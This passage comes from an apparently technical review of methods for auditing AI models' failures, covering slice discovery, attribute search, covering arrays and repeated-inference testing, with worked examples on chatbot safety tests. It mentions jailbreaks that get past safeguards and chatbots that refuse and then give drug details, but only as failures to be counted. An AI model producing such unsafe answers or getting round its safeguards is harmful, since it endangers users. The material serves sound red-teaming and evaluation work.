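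For each misclassified image, CB-SLICE measures the influence of concept i as

(1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1, ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the model's probability that the concept is present, ŷ is its prediction, and D measures how much the prediction changes. The method keeps the most influential concepts and clusters the misclassified images by the values of those concepts. To describe a cluster, it overwrites concepts again and lists those that most affect whether an image belongs to the cluster.

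In a dataset of land birds and water birds, one cluster contained land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water, so a watery background, the usual explanation for such errors, may not fully explain them. CB-SLICE also pointed to size. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. By contrast, for a cluster of misclassified photos of women, Domino's phrase-matching suggested the keyword "man".

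The concepts can also help separate two causes of failure. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the model failed on one cluster because it read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the remedy would be better digit recognition. In another cluster, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. The training data had few examples of that pair in the colour shown, so the remedy there would be more examples.

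Chatbots are not concept bottleneck models, and even for image classifiers someone has to supply a suitable list of concepts. CB-SLICE also forms its clusters from errors alone, so its description can explain those errors but doesn't show how often the model fails on similar images.

### Diagnosing failures one at a time

A language model's wrong answer often contains evidence of what went wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses this evidence to sort failures by type. ErrorMap gives a language model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct answer requires, finds the first major mistake, and gives it a short label.

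The language model then groups the labels into categories. It drafts categories from a first batch of labels, revises them as it reads more batches, and reviews the final list. After assigning every failure to a category, it can repeat the process within each category to create subcategories.

ErrorAtlas comes from applying ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets. The team sampled about 10% of the failures, roughly 7,000, and derived 17 main categories, including logical errors, missing parts of an answer, misread instructions and unjustified refusals. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors were more technical, such as miscalculations and omissions.

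To check the categories, the team had a second language model fit failures into the taxonomy and reported 95.2% coverage. In another test, a judge model compared each failure's assigned category with a random alternative and chose the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a random alternative is usually far from right, so this test is easier than choosing between similar categories would be. The team also compared ErrorMap's results for GPT-4o on one benchmark with an earlier manual analysis and found similar proportions.

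This approach is useful for a safety audit because it uses the chatbot's answers. In Anthropic's tests on illegal substances, for example, it might pick out the answers where the chatbot refuses and then gives practical details. However, the categories describe mistakes, not requests, so if 30% of a chatbot's failures are "refuses, then helps", the auditor still doesn't know which requests lead to that failure or how often. To find out, the auditor needs a description that can be applied to a request before anyone has seen the answer, such as "asks how to use an illegal drug".

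### A study with human readers

Most research on slice discovery has assumed that if people can describe a cluster, the description identifies a real weakness. Johnson and colleagues tested this assumption with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. They used naturally occurring errors from an image model that detects everyday objects. In each error, the model had missed an airplane, train, giraffe, pair of skis or piece of broccoli that was in the image.

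For each object, the researchers took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four groups of randomly chosen errors. Three students independently examined each of the resulting 60 slices. A student saw up to 20 images from a slice with the model's result on each, wrote a single description of the group, and marked the images that fitted it. The students did not know which method had produced a slice.

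The 15 students wrote 12 hypotheses each, or 180 in total. To test a hypothesis, the researchers searched the dataset for images that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 such images for 136 hypotheses and set aside the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these images than on a comparison sample of images of the same object.

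Only 51% of the 136 hypotheses were correct. The share was 73% when people looked at Domino's slices, 49% with PlaneSpot's slices and 35% with randomly chosen errors. Domino's lead over the randomly chosen errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not.

Students nevertheless found PlaneSpot's slices easier to describe than the random groups. On average, their descriptions fitted 12.8 of the 20 images, compared with 12.9 for Domino and 8.8 for the random groups. But hypotheses that fitted more images were not more likely to be correct. Among Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods. The correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero.

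The students often disagreed about what a slice contained. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that they all described as some version of "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Two annotators judged the descriptions, which counted as equivalent if either annotator said they were, so a stricter rule would have found more disagreement. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this variety by treating each description as a separate hypothesis to test.

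The study was small, and its participants were not experts in the subject matter. Doctors reading X-rays or moderators reading comments might form better hypotheses. But the photos showed things almost anyone can recognise, such as giraffes, and prompts and answers in several languages would probably be harder to interpret.

### How a coherent slice can mislead

A slice's coherence depends only on the examples in it, but the correctness of its description depends on how often the model fails among all examples that fit the description, most of which may lie outside the slice.

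Suppose a method that takes the outcome into account returns two clusters of 25 prompts each from the 9,000-prompt test, which has one bad cell and an overall failure rate of 3%. A reader describes the first cluster as "requests framed as fiction" and the second as "Swahili requests about weapons", and every prompt fits its cluster's description.

| | Framed as fiction | Swahili and weapons |
|---|---|---|
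| Failures in the cluster | 18 of 25 (72%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Prompts in the cluster that fit the description | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Failures among all prompts that fit | 18 of 600 (3%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The model has a real weakness on Swahili weapons requests, although it is smaller than it appears from the cluster. The model does no worse than usual on prompts framed as fiction, even though that cluster is equally coherent and looks equally alarming. The test contains 600 fiction prompts, and the model handles 582 of them safely. The cluster looks alarming because the method gathered all 18 failures and left out nearly all the safe answers.

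Domino and PlaneSpot are designed to return groups with many errors, so they tend to pick an unrepresentative sample of the group that a reader then names. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why coherence did not predict correctness in their study. CB-SLICE and ErrorMap carry the greatest risk of an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out correct answers altogether. Clustering inputs without their outcomes carries less risk.

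To solve the problem, the auditor needs examples from outside the cluster that fit the description, especially safe ones, rather than more examples from the same cluster. Several students asked for something similar, and one wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to see how good a description was.

### Measuring the whole described group

Johnson and colleagues could not inspect every image for 180 hypotheses, so they used CLIP to rank the images by similarity to each description, looked at up to 80 of the closest, and kept the first 40 that actually fitted it. The people choosing the images did not know the model's error rate on the images the student had marked, so it could not influence their choices.

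The ranking introduced a bias of its own. CLIP seems to favour clear, unobstructed views, which are easier for the model under test. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. For this reason, the main analysis compared each group with a sample that CLIP had also selected. The researchers then repeated the analysis in two other ways:

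| How they chose and compared images | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description, compared with a CLIP sample of the object | 73% | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| Closest to the description, compared with all images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% | 37% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name, compared with all images of the object | 89% | 67% | 48% | 68% |

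The methods are in the same order in every row, and coherence did not predict correctness in any of them. The percentages are much less certain, because between 37% and 68% of the students' hypotheses were correct depending on how the researchers collected the images.

Labelling every example avoids the bias of looking only at the closest matches. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this. The user supplies a description, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into the question "Is the text related to Muslims?" In its most accurate automatic setting, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those examples as a guide to label the whole dataset. The texts labelled "yes" form the slice, whether or not the audited system handled them correctly.

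Keyword search is cheaper but misses too much. In one set of hotel reviews, only 6% of those about location contained the word "location". Researchers read many of these reviews and wrote a longer list of keywords, including "walk" and "neighborhood", but it still caught only 65%. They estimate that labeling 6,000 online comments for one description would cost about $1.70 with SemSlicer and $432 with human labelers.

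Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices with known members, including seven on which a classifier did significantly worse than average. Using SemSlicer's versions of the slices, they found all seven weaknesses, with one false alarm. The descriptions were given in advance, so the test measures how well SemSlicer can check a hypothesis, not how well anyone can come up with one.

### When the matching is wrong

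Tagging mistakes can distort the measured failure rate of a rare slice. Chen and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter little in HiBug2 because a few wrongly tagged images hardly change a slice's average, but this is true only of large slices. Suppose a language model searches 9,000 prompts for the 50 Swahili requests about weapons. It finds 45 of them but wrongly accepts 2% of the other 8,950 prompts, which adds 179. If the audited model fails on 40% of the 45 and 2.8% of the 179, the measured failure rate is 23 out of 224, or 10%. This is far below the 40% rate among the correct matches, even though the matcher is right about 98% of the time.

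SemSlicer's results show the same effect. Yang and colleagues scored its slices with F1, which is high only when a slice includes few wrong examples and misses few that belong. In the automatic setting, the average F1 was 85% on a hate-speech test where each group made up 12% to 15% of the examples, but 57% on online comments where the groups made up 0.5% to 3%. For comments about gay people, the classifier's accuracy was 10.7 points below its overall level when human labels defined the group, but only 5.7 points below with SemSlicer's labels.

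Some of the apparent mistakes came from the human labels. The team read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included but the human annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them belonged. Some of these mentioned Pride without using the word "gay".

Matching errors distort the measured failure rate most when they depend on the same features as the failures. Suppose a matcher that handles Swahili poorly recognises 30 bluntly worded weapons requests but misses 20 indirect ones. If the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 6 of the blunt requests and 14 of the indirect ones, the measured rate is 20% instead of 40%. This can happen even when the overall matching score is high. Matching errors can also overstate a problem. SemSlicer's false alarm was a slice of hateful and harmless messages about gay people, where its selection made the classifier look about seven points worse than it was.

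The description may also be too vague to determine which examples match it. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues had to decide that an image needed at least one person, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. A researcher who tried SemSlicer wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, but asked for texts about "gender" and got many that merely contained words like "she". After changing the description, the researcher agreed with most of the matches.

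An auditor can correct false matches by hand. A person who reads Swahili could check all 224 matches in the example in an afternoon and remove the 179 that don't belong. Missed examples are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 8,776 prompts. To save labelling time, Zhang and colleagues tested a program that learns from the examples a person has already labelled as in or out of a slice, then selects the unlabelled examples it can classify with the least certainty for the person to label next. On several slices of a toxicity dataset, this approach achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels. For 9,000 prompts, that would mean 180 to 900 judgements per description.

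Even perfect matching can't help when too few examples exist. Johnson and colleagues had to set aside 44 of their 180 hypotheses for this reason. An auditor with only three prompts that fit a description has to write or collect more to get a meaningful failure rate.

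## Searching combinations of recorded attributes

If testers record each prompt's attributes as they write it, nobody has to guess later what a group of prompts has in common or search for the prompts that fit a description. The results form a table with one row per prompt and columns such as language, harm category, prompt format, number of turns and whether the answer was unsafe. A slice is then a conjunction, a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "the language is Swahili and the harm is weapons".

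With m attributes of v values each, the number of slices with exactly l conditions is

C(m, l) × vˡ

where C(m, l) is the number of ways to choose l attributes from m. Adding these up from l = 1 to L gives the number of slices with up to L conditions. For five attributes of ten values each, and a test of 9,000 prompts, the counts are:

| Conditions | Ways to choose the attributes | Slices | Average prompts per slice |
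|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 900 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 50,000 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.09 |

A computer can search these 161,050 slices quickly, so the number of prompts limits a test of this size more than computing time does. With 20 attributes of ten values each, however, the slices with exactly five conditions already number 1.55 billion. Search methods differ mainly in which slices they skip and what they can miss as a result.

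A smaller test makes the differences visible. Suppose it has 400 prompts, 50 for each combination of two languages, two harms and two formats. The model gives 58 unsafe answers, a failure rate of 14.5%:

| Unsafe answers out of 50 | Weapons, plain | Weapons, fiction | Drugs, plain | Drugs, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 20 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

There are 26 possible slices: six with one condition, 12 with two and eight with three. Of the 58 failures, 50 are on Swahili weapons requests.

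### SliceFinder's search by levels

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, arrange the possible slices in a lattice, a diagram in which each level adds one condition. Their program, SliceFinder, starts with the one-condition slices and works down. For each slice it computes an effect size:

√2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

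If the loss is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the average loss is the failure rate p and the variance is p(1 − p). By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

SliceFinder reports a slice if its effect size reaches a threshold and it passes a significance test. The program uses a procedure called alpha-investing to adjust for the number of tests. It then adds conditions only to the slices that did not qualify, and skips any combination that lies inside a slice it has already reported. It stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has no more to check.

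In the 400-prompt test, the failure rate is 27% for Swahili prompts and 2% for English ones, an effect size of 0.76. It is 26% for prompts about weapons and 3% for prompts about drugs, an effect size of 0.69. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, SliceFinder reports both the Swahili and weapons slices. Fiction has an effect size of only 0.14, so the program combines it with other conditions. It skips "fiction and Swahili" and "fiction and weapons" because they lie inside slices already reported. It then checks the remaining combinations, such as "English and drugs", and finds no more slices to report.

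The report therefore lists Swahili and weapons as two separate weaknesses, although the model fails on only 4% of the Swahili drug requests and 2% of the English weapons requests. SliceFinder never examines Swahili weapons requests as a slice of their own, and they account for most of the failures.

SliceFinder would do better on the 9,000-prompt test with one bad cell among 180. The Swahili slice has an effect size of 0.11 and the weapons slice 0.18, so neither qualifies. SliceFinder would then combine them and find the cell, whose effect size is 1.02. The search is more likely to overlook a bad cell when the cell is large enough to make the broader slices look bad too.

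Chung and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted large slices with short descriptions. An auditor with time for a second step can easily work around the rule by running the search again inside each reported slice.

They also tried a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly into groups with different failure rates. A tree never returns overlapping groups, so after splitting on language it can't report weapons as one group across all languages. To compare the methods, they flipped half the labels in randomly chosen slices and measured how well each method recovered the affected examples. On artificial data, the lattice search did better than the tree, and both did much better than K-means clustering.

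### SliceLine's score and bounds

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that SliceFinder's rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. Their method ranks all slices by one score:

score = α × (slice failure rate / overall failure rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of examples in the whole test. The first part rewards a high failure rate and the second penalises a small slice, with α setting the balance. The whole test always scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0.

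SliceLine can find the best slices without checking every one. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove prompts, so the number of prompts and the number of failures can never rise, although the failure rate can. SliceLine uses this to compute an upper bound on the score of any narrower slice, assuming that the slice keeps as many failures as possible and has whatever permitted size gives the highest score. If the bound is 0 or less, or no higher than the worst score on the current list of best slices, SliceLine drops the narrower slice and every slice inside it.

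On the 400-prompt test, with α at 0.95, a minimum size of 50 prompts and a request for the single best slice, the search goes like this:

1. SliceLine scores the six one-condition slices. Swahili leads with 0.77. English has only four failures, and even a slice of 50 prompts that contained all four would score −0.78, so SliceLine drops every combination that includes English. Drugs has six failures and a ceiling of −0.51, so its combinations go too.
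2. Five of the 12 two-condition slices remain. SliceLine counts their failures, and "Swahili and weapons" takes the lead with 2.18.
3. Two of the eight three-condition slices remain. "Swahili, weapons and plain" lies inside "weapons and plain", which has 21 failures, so it can't score above 1.45, and SliceLine drops it uncounted. "Swahili, weapons and fiction" has a ceiling of 2.76. SliceLine counts it, and with a score of 2.63 it wins.

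SliceLine scored 12 of the 26 slices and can guarantee that none of the other 14 would score higher than the best of those 12. The guarantee applies only to this scoring function, though. With α at 0.8, "Swahili and weapons" would score highest instead, because the penalty for small slices is larger.

The choice of α matters even more on the 9,000-prompt test. At an α of 0.95, the bad cell scores 2.74 and the weapons slice scores 0.26. Lowering α to 0.9 puts the bad cell, the Swahili slice and the weapons slice all below 0, so SliceLine would report none of them. An auditor looking for small cells needs an α very close to 1.

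A high score also does not show that a weakness is real. Repantis and colleagues used SliceLine in two benchmark audits and found groups with high error rates, but their checks against chance did not confirm any pattern.

The bounds save less work when attributes are strongly correlated, because slices with many conditions can still be large. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on some datasets of this kind. *Divisi* (2025), a tool for exploring subgroups interactively, gives up the guarantee for speed. It runs an approximate search and lets the user re-rank and refine the results.

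### DivExplorer and credit for each attribute

*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, presents DivExplorer. The tool lists every slice above a minimum size, with no score to tune, and reports each slice's divergence, which is its failure rate minus the overall rate.

DivExplorer builds the list with frequent-pattern mining, a family of algorithms best known for finding products that shoppers often buy together. A pair of products can be common only if each product is common, so the algorithm starts with the common single items, combines them into pairs, discards the rare pairs, and goes on to triples. DivExplorer does this with attribute values and counts the failures at the same time as the examples. It doesn't stop when a slice looks bad enough, so it would report "Swahili and weapons" in the 400-prompt test even after finding Swahili and weapons separately.

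A complete list can be very long. DivExplorer can shorten it by removing any slice whose divergence barely changes when one of its conditions is dropped. If the auditor ignores changes of up to 5 percentage points, "Swahili and fiction" is removed, because its divergence of 17.5 points is only 5 above that of Swahili alone. "Swahili, weapons and fiction" stays, because dropping the fiction condition would lower the divergence from 45.5 points to 35.5.

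Pastor and colleagues then divide a slice's divergence among its conditions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. The conditions join the slice one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in divergence when it joins. Because the result depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. The credit for condition a in slice I is

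Σ |J|! (|I| − |J| − 1)! / |I|! × [Δ(J and a) − Δ(J)]

where Δ is divergence and the sum runs over every set J of the slice's other conditions, including the empty set.

The two conditions in "Swahili and weapons" can be added in either order. Swahili adds 12.5 points if it is added first and 24 if it is added after weapons, so its credit is the average, 18.25. Weapons adds 11.5 points if it is added first and 23 if it is added after Swahili, so its credit is 17.25. The two credits sum to the slice's divergence of 35.5 points. For the slice that also includes fiction, the credits are 20.3 for Swahili, 19.3 for weapons and 5.8 for fiction. An auditor could conclude that fiction matters much less than the other two conditions.

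Shapley values split a joint effect evenly between the conditions involved, so the credits do not show that Swahili and weapons are each almost harmless without the other. An auditor still has to look at the separate cells to see this. Duplicated information causes a similar problem. If every Swahili prompt in a test also came from the same translation program, language and program would each get half the credit, and no one could work out from those results which was responsible.

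Pastor and colleagues applied DivExplorer to COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS rated 8.8% of people who did not reoffend as high-risk. Among those who were African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, the figure was 30.8%. DivExplorer attributed the largest share of this difference to the prior offences, followed by race, and little to being male. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) uses the same method on law students' grades. For the group it examines, the method attributed most of the difference to being Black, a little to a low admission-test score, and almost none to being male.

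Adding a condition can also reduce a slice's divergence. Among all African-American men, the rate of false high-risk ratings was 6.2 points above the overall rate, but among those with no prior offences it was only 0.9 points above. Pastor and colleagues call such a condition corrective. In a safety test, a corrective condition could show where the model's safeguards work, such as a format in which it handles Swahili weapons requests well.

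DivExplorer can also average an attribute value's effect over all the slices it could join. In a test on 50,000 artificial examples with ten on-off attributes, errors depended on three of the attributes having the same value. The averaged effect identified those three, even though, taken one at a time, they looked no worse than the others and some irrelevant attributes looked worse by chance.

### Subset scans

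The methods described so far allow only one value per attribute in each slice. If a model is weak in three related languages, they have to find each language separately. Subset scans allow several values per attribute, so one slice can cover prompts in Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba about weapons or explosives.

This makes the number of possible slices far larger. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, calculate that four attributes with five values each give about a million slices. Five attributes with ten values each give about 10¹⁵.

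Their scan starts from an expected probability of failure for each example and looks for the slice where failures exceed expectation most clearly. The score compares two explanations of the results in a slice. In one, the expected probabilities are right. In the other, the odds of failure are q times higher throughout the slice:

score = max over q of [log q × (number of failures) − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + q pᵢ)]

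where pᵢ is the expected probability for example i. Suppose the model fails on 6 of 50 prompts in each of the six cells in that slice, and the expected rate is 2.8%. Each cell alone scores 4.4, but all six together score 26.1. By pooling them, the scan can detect a weakness that is faint in every cell.

The scan searches one attribute at a time instead of trying every combination of values. It holds the other attributes fixed and finds the highest-scoring subset of, say, the languages. A mathematical property of the score lets it rank the languages so that the best subset is always a group at the top of the ranking. For ten languages, it then has to check ten subsets instead of 1,023. It moves on to the next attribute and repeats until the score stops rising. Because the search stops when changing any one attribute wouldn't raise the score, it can miss the best slice overall. Boxer, McFowland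 and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, therefore restart it several times from random slices.

Zhang and Neill planted errors in artificial data and compared the scan with lasso, a regression method that keeps only the most useful combinations of attributes. Lasso was better at detecting errors concentrated in one combination of two or three attributes. When the errors were spread over eight related combinations, the scan recovered 75% of the affected examples and lasso recovered 35%. A scan is therefore better suited to finding a weakness shared by several languages or types of harm than one confined to a single combination.

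The scan's flexibility can also produce slices that are hard to interpret. On COMPAS data, it found that women charged with misdemeanours who had a risk score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10 had a predicted reoffending rate of 38% but an actual rate of 21%. Nothing obvious connects those five scores. Zhang and Neill had already added a penalty for complicated slices, which removed two other attributes from the description.

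Boxer and colleagues' version compares each group with its counterpart, for example Black women with women who are not Black. A safety tester could use it to compare Swahili prompts with prompts on the same topics in other languages. The tester would then be less likely to mistake a difference between topics for a weakness in Swahili.

### What minimum support leaves out

Most of these searches depend on a minimum slice size, called the minimum support. If a slice is too small, every slice inside it is also too small, so the method can discard them all at once. *AutoSlicer* (2022) combines this minimum with a limit on the number of conditions.

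Sagadeeva and Boehm show how much computation this can save on a dataset of 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo. The dataset has 75.6 million attribute values, but only 209 of them occur in at least 1% of the rows. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. The search gave no information about the other 75.6 million values or any combination that included them.

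On a safety test, the same filter can remove exactly the slices that the auditor wants to find. In the 9,000-prompt test, each language has 900 prompts, each harm category 500 and each cell 50:

| Minimum support | Slices that remain |
|---|---|
| 10% (900 prompts) | 10 languages |
| 5% (450 prompts) | 10 languages and 18 harm categories |
| 1% (90 prompts) | 10 languages and 18 harm categories |
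| 0.5% (45 prompts) | All of these and the 180 cells |

SliceLine's default minimum slice size is 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. That is 90 prompts here, so SliceLine would discard the Swahili weapons cell whatever its failure rate. Pastor and colleagues used a threshold of 10% for their main COMPAS results. Here, that threshold would leave only the slices defined by language alone.

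They give two reasons for ignoring small slices: the measured rates are noisy, and a weakness that affects more of the data matters more. The first applies equally to safety tests, but the second is weaker there because a slice's share of a test depends on how many prompts the testers wrote, not on how many people send such requests or how much harm an answer could do. If a test has only 40 prompts in Hausa, a threshold of 90 prompts excludes Hausa and every combination that includes it, even if the model fails on half of those 40 prompts. An audit should therefore list the slices below its threshold as untested.

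How an auditor divides numerical attributes into ranges also affects support. Pastor and colleagues prove that splitting a range into finer parts never hides a divergence, because at least one part must diverge as much as the whole. In the COMPAS data, people with more than seven prior offences diverged more than those with more than three. But each part has fewer examples, so splitting "more than three turns" into several ranges could leave every range below the support threshold.

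Lowering the threshold does not add prompts to the small cells, and it is best to plan for those cells before the test begins.

### Covering every pair of values

Software testers have long had to choose which combinations of settings to try. Their usual solution is a covering array, a set of tests in which every pair of values from different attributes occurs at least once. In this example, four attributes have three values each:

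| Test | Language | Harm | Format | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Weapons | Plain | 1 |
| 2 | English | Drugs | Fiction | 3 |
| 3 | English | Fraud | Translation | 5 |
| 4 | Swahili | Weapons | Fiction | 5 |
| 5 | Swahili | Drugs | Translation | 1 |
| 6 | Swahili | Fraud | Plain | 3 |
| 7 | Hindi | Weapons | Translation | 3 |
| 8 | Hindi | Drugs | Plain | 5 |
| 9 | Hindi | Fraud | Fiction | 1 |

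There are 81 full combinations, but these nine tests contain all 54 pairs. For example, test 4 combines Swahili with weapons, and test 9 combines fiction with one turn.

The savings increase with the number of attributes. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six tests that covers every pair of values for ten on-off settings, which have 1,024 full combinations. Ten tests are enough for 126 such settings, according to a formula cited in the paper.

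Some pairs may be impossible, such as a single-turn conversation with a request that escalates over several messages. When such pairs must be excluded, finding the smallest array is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Testers can instead use an array slightly larger than necessary.

Testing pairs of settings is sensible for ordinary software because most faults depend on only a few settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites research on several software projects in which testing all pairs could detect over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%.

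A chatbot, by contrast, may fail on only some prompts in a cell. If it fails on 40% of Swahili weapons requests, test 4 has a 60% chance of producing a safe answer and missing the weakness. The auditor needs six different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Six prompts are too few to estimate the failure rate, since even with 50, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

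If test 4 does fail, the cause is unclear too, because the prompt contains six pairs of attribute values. The failure could come from Swahili and weapons, from fiction and five turns, or from neither. A weakness that needs three particular values may not appear, since the nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples.

A covering array is more useful as a plan for spreading prompts across combinations than as a complete test. Suppose a test has ten languages, 18 harm categories, five formats and three conversation lengths. There are 2,700 full combinations, but 180 tests can cover every pair. Repeating the plan 50 times with newly written prompts gives 9,000 prompts, 50 for each pairing of language and harm. If the testers also vary the format and length used with each pairing, the repeats will cover many of the three-way combinations.

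### Failures that a smaller set of tests misses

Measuring how much a reduced set of tests misses requires running the full set as well. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test*, using models that answer questions about pictures. They changed the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the wording in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Each of the 1,500 questions therefore had 20 versions with a changed picture, 20 with changed wording and 400 with both. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred or only the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "brown" with both changes.

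The researchers selected the questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and in all 40 versions with a single change, then looked at its answers to the 400 versions with two changes. For two models in the Qwen family, fewer than 0.6% of these answers were wrong, but 29% and 26% of the questions had at least one wrong answer.

A tester with less time might try only the 25 combinations in which both changes are at full strength. Of the questions that also passed these tests, 14% and 11% still failed on at least one of the other 375 combinations. With the 100 combinations in which both changes had equal strength, these figures fell to 8% and 7%. A milder change was not always safer, partly because each strength altered different characters in the question.

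Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays, treating the two types of change and their two strengths as four attributes. An array of 25 tests found 53% and 57% of the questions that had a failure, compared with about 43% for 25 random tests. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found 80% in both cases. The arrays included every pair of values, but many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four.

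Running the failed tests again reproduced about 90% of the failures, so random variation explains little of the gap. The failures were wrong answers about pictures rather than harmful answers, and the percentages would be different in a safety test. The study does show that a model can pass every test of a single change and every test in a sensible selection of pairs, yet still fail on many of the same questions under other combinations.

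### Coverage measured inside the model

A covering array can include only attributes that somebody has listed. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures which combinations of concepts a set of prompts activates inside the model. The researchers record the model's middle-layer representations of 100 harmful prompts. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce these representations to 64 directions, and treat those directions as safety concepts.

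A prompt activates a concept if its representation lies far enough along that direction. Pairwise concept coverage, one of RACC's six measures, is the share of all concept pairs that at least one prompt activates together:

coverage = pairs activated together by some prompt / all pairs

With 64 concepts, there are 2,016 pairs. A tester can compute the coverage without judging any answers, but needs access to the model's internals.

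The researchers added different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests to test whether useful prompts raised pairwise coverage more. On one benchmark, averaged over three models, successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) raised coverage by 6.9%, and other harmful requests raised it by 6.0%. Rephrased versions of existing prompts raised it by only 0.7%, and harmless prompts by 0.4%. Older measures based on individual neurons did worse, because harmless prompts raised them by an average of 22%.

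RACC's concepts are mathematical directions without names, so a tester can't tell from an uncovered pair what to write next, as they could from a named pair like "Swahili and weapons". The measure also counts a pair as covered after one prompt, whether or not the model answered safely. For Qwen 2.5, one of the three models, the original prompts already covered nearly all the pairs, yet the researchers still had successful jailbreaks to add.

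## Choosing where to test next on a limited budget

A covering array sets every test case before testing begins, whereas an adaptive test uses the results so far to plan each step. Adaptive testing lets testers focus a limited budget where failures are likely, but because earlier results determine which data they collect, the failures they find are not a random sample.

### Why a few tries miss failures

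If a prompt fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of N safe answers in a row is

(1 − p)ᴺ

For a prompt that fails 2% of the time, this falls from 90% with five tries to 5% with 150. Rarer failures can escape even the longer run:

| Failure probability per try | Chance of no failure in 5 tries | Chance of no failure in 150 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | Almost 0% |
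| 2% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about 3/p tries, where p is the failure rate per try. That is 149 tries at a 2% failure rate and about 3,000 at 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes testing each prompt only once or a few times as common benchmark practice. A 2% failure rate still matters, because a user who sends the same request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

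The average unsafe rate doesn't show how many more prompts would fail if each were tried more times. If 1,000 prompts each fail 2% of the time, five tries each produce about 100 unsafe answers out of 5,000, spread over about 96 prompts. With 150 tries each, the unsafe rate is still 2%, but about 952 prompts have failed at least once. This is why Broadwater and Broadwater found about twice as many failing prompts in Qwen 2.5 7B with 150 tries each as with five, at nearly the same unsafe rate. In Gemma 3n E4B, the rate was 0.63% in both runs, but the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

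On a limited budget, testing new prompts usually gives a more precise estimate of a slice's failure rate than repeating the same ones. Suppose a tester can collect 150 answers to Swahili weapons requests, and the model always fails on 40% of such requests and never on the rest. One answer to each of 150 prompts gives a failure rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, while 50 answers to each of three prompts give a standard error of 28 points. Repeated tries are useful for finding prompts on which the model rarely fails.

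### Predicting which prompts will fail later

Broadwater and Broadwater's five-try run took 28,470 answers per model. Another 150 tries for each of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had not yet failed would take 738,450. The researchers wanted to know whether testing only some of these prompts would find many of the hidden failures, meaning prompts that were safe in five tries but failed at least once in 150.

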